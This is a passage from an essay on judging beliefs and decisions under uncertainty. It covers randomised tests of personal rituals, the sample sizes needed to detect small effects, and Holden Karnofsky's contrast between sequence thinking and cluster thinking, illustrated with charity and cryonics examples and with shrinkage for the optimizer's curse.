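The simplest way to test a ritual is to toss a coin each time to decide whether to perform it, then compare the results. If the commuter with the lucky green tie chose for himself, he might wear it on days when he already expected light traffic, and the tie would then seem to work. Tossing a coin also breaks the link between actions that always occur together, the link that kept people pressing Catania and Cutts's useless button.

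The test works well for large effects, but small ones take far more trials to detect. By the usual statistical standard, a player needs about 20 games with a ritual and 20 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that it raises her win rate from 50 to 90 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, she needs nearly 400 of each. Few people would go to that trouble, so for small effects they have to rely mostly on a model. The commuter knows of no way for a tie to affect traffic, and that is a better reason to stop wearing it than a dozen mornings of data.

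Nobody should test a precaution by omitting it if that could be disastrous. A driver who stopped wearing a seat belt for a month would probably have no accident, and so would learn nothing about how well the belt protects them.

### Limiting the weight of one model

When neither scoring nor trials are possible, a person can still limit how much any one model influences a decision. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each question in a chain and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of the uncertain ones, no matter how extreme their conclusions are.

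Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. To allow for errors, his sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccination twice and cuts the estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that for vaccination, which is easy to reach when the estimate counts all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak argument for space research and chooses vaccination.

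Karnofsky argues that long chains of reasoning are fragile. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson's argument rests on ten propositions, each of which he thinks is 50 to 80 per cent likely. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 11 per cent. If just one of them really had a chance of 1 in 100,000, the total would fall to about one in a million. Karnofsky adds that overlooking conditions usually makes an unconventional plan look better than it is.

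Shrinking the estimates, the correction for the optimizer's curse, can have a similar effect. Suppose the true values of charities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 12 with a standard error of 5 shrinks to 9.6, while an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.1. This result depends on the bell curve, which makes a true value of 1,000 almost impossible. If a few charities really are hundreds of times better than the rest, shrinking the estimates this much could lead a donor to miss them.

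Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not to more accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can find no fault in an argument and still give it little influence. So the card player can combine Demski's two rules by keeping the model that predicts best while limiting how much she stakes on it.

In support, the essay notes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models, and it quotes the statistician Nate Silver on evidence that group forecasts tend to beat individual ones. This evidence concerns forecast accuracy, so it only indirectly supports limiting the weight of extreme arguments. Several perspectives can also share the same mistake, as can the models in an ensemble.

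Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes every assumption visible. Cluster thinking is harder to describe and check, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. A donor who prefers one charity can give more weight to the perspectives that favour it, perhaps without noticing. She can guard against this by writing down the weights before she works out which charity each perspective supports.
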